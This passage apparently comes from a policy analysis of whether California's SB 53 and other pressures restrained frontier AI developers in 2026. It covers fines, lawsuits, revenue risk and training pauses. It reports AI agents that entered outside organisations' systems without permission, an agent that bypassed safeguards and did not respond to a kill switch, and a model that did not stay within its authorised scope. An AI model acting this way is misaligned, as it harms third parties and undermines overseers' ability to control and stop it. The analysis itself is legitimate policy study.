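Lost business could cost a developer much more than a fine. The Indian Express (2026) reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Many of them can leave without cancelling a long contract. At the company's third-quarter pace, 1% of a year's revenue is about $680 million. Even a 10% chance of a safety scandal that lost it that much would mean an expected loss of $68 million, hundreds of times the expected SB 53 fine.

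Recent evidence suggests that customers don't always leave a developer after a safety incident. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Its revenue in the following quarter was about $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year, and each of its five largest customers spent a record amount. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, but there was no obvious loss of customers. A company buying help with software may care more about how well Claude writes code than about an accident in a test. Reputation may matter more to regulators and prospective employees than to these customers.

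#### Lawsuits

The total fine in Bonta's suit could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. Treating each of 80 incidents as one violation would give $200,000, but counting every person who received a misleading safety assurance would give $2.5 billion if there were one million of them.

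Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he objects to. Florida's Attorney General has asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Stopping work on a new model for even a few weeks could cost a leading developer more than a hundred times the maximum fine under SB 53. A lawsuit can therefore deter a developer even if the developer is likely to win.

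### What held developers back in 2026

A developer may pause because of the law, its own policy, an incident, commercial interest, or several of these together. For example, an incident might reveal a danger, and the developer's policy might then require a pause. To judge each cause, an analyst should ask whether the pause would have happened without it.

| Restraint | Likeliest main cause | Evidence that would change this judgement |
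|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Federal export powers | Records of an Anthropic decision to withdraw it before the government acted |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Incidents | Plans for the pauses from before the incidents, or a regulator's request |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company policy after poor test results | Sales forecasts that made the release unattractive, or a regulator's request |
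| Anthropic's pause of cyber tests and higher-risk training | Incidents | Similar pauses at developers that had no incident |
| Anthropic's delay in training a new model | Unclear | A written security condition for training, and the document that contained it |

#### Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of the government forcing a developer to hold back a model. The government used its export powers, which were not designed as a safety standard for frontier AI.

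If the government doesn't specify its criteria, as ARI complained, developers can't easily tell what they must do to release a model. Such a power may bind developers tightly without making models much safer. For example, if Anthropic restored access as soon as the government allowed it, without adding safeguards, the suspension would have done little except delay the model.

#### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

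OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported. It paused training again in September after an agent bypassed several safeguards and, according to Tom's Hardware, did not respond to a kill switch. Both pauses are strongly linked to incidents. The White House Accord can't have caused either pause, because the companies signed it later, on 29 September. California's formal investigation can't have caused the August pause, because it opened afterwards.

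The EU's enforcement powers began 16 days before OpenAI's August announcement, so they could have caused the pause in training. But those powers applied to other developers too, so if they had caused it, developers without a recent incident should also have paused training.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This looks like a company following its own safety judgment, but the motive may also have been commercial, since customers have little use for an agent that ignores its instructions. The two motives could lead to different decisions if customers wanted a later model badly enough to overlook the same problem.

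The KSL report also mentioned critics who thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's public calls for a slowdown were meant to please investors before the companies listed their shares. That motive is possible, but a training pause costs more than a public statement, so the criticism applies better to the calls than to the pauses.

#### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after four of its models entered outsiders' systems without permission. According to The Indian Express, the company blamed a test environment run by another firm, which had allowed internet access against instructions, and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. Whatever the law required, the pause was a sensible response to a faulty environment.

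The cause of the month-long training delay is harder to identify. Anthropic said it delayed training a powerful new model to better protect its technology from theft. Its safety policy and its framework under SB 53 both cover the security of model weights, but the company also has a commercial reason to keep its most valuable product away from competitors.

If starting 30 days late delayed the release by 30 days, the delay would cost about $234 million on the assumptions used earlier ($7.8 million a day). No company would accept that loss only to avoid a $1 million fine. SB 53 could still have influenced the decision through the publicity that a breach would bring, but confirming this would require internal documents.

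Across these cases, changes in developers' behaviour are most clearly linked to incidents and federal export powers, followed closely by OpenAI's internal tests. SB 53 visibly changed documents, but evidence that it changed testing or release decisions is missing.

### Why a quiet year is ambiguous

Supporters and critics of the law can both cite a year without penalties as evidence. Developers may have obeyed the law, perhaps because it stopped them from weakening their practices. It is also possible that the law demanded little, or that the state missed the breaches.

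A year without a public penalty is weak evidence that every developer complied. Suppose an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that all developers complied and that at least one committed a serious breach. Suppose also that a year without a public penalty has a 98% chance if all complied and, because investigations are slow and confidential, an 85% chance if there was a serious breach. After such a year, the probability of full compliance rises from 50% to only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.85), or 54%.

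If the state's first incident summary records no critical incidents for 2026, the many escapes that Bonta alleges probably fell outside the law's definition or went unreported, but anonymous totals alone can't show which. From 2027 the Attorney General must also publish an anonymised yearly report on whistleblowers' disclosures. If employees described incidents that clearly met the definition and developers had reported none, underreporting would be the better explanation.

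If developers reported several incidents to the state, that would show they were giving it information the public did not have, but not whether the law had caused them to do so.
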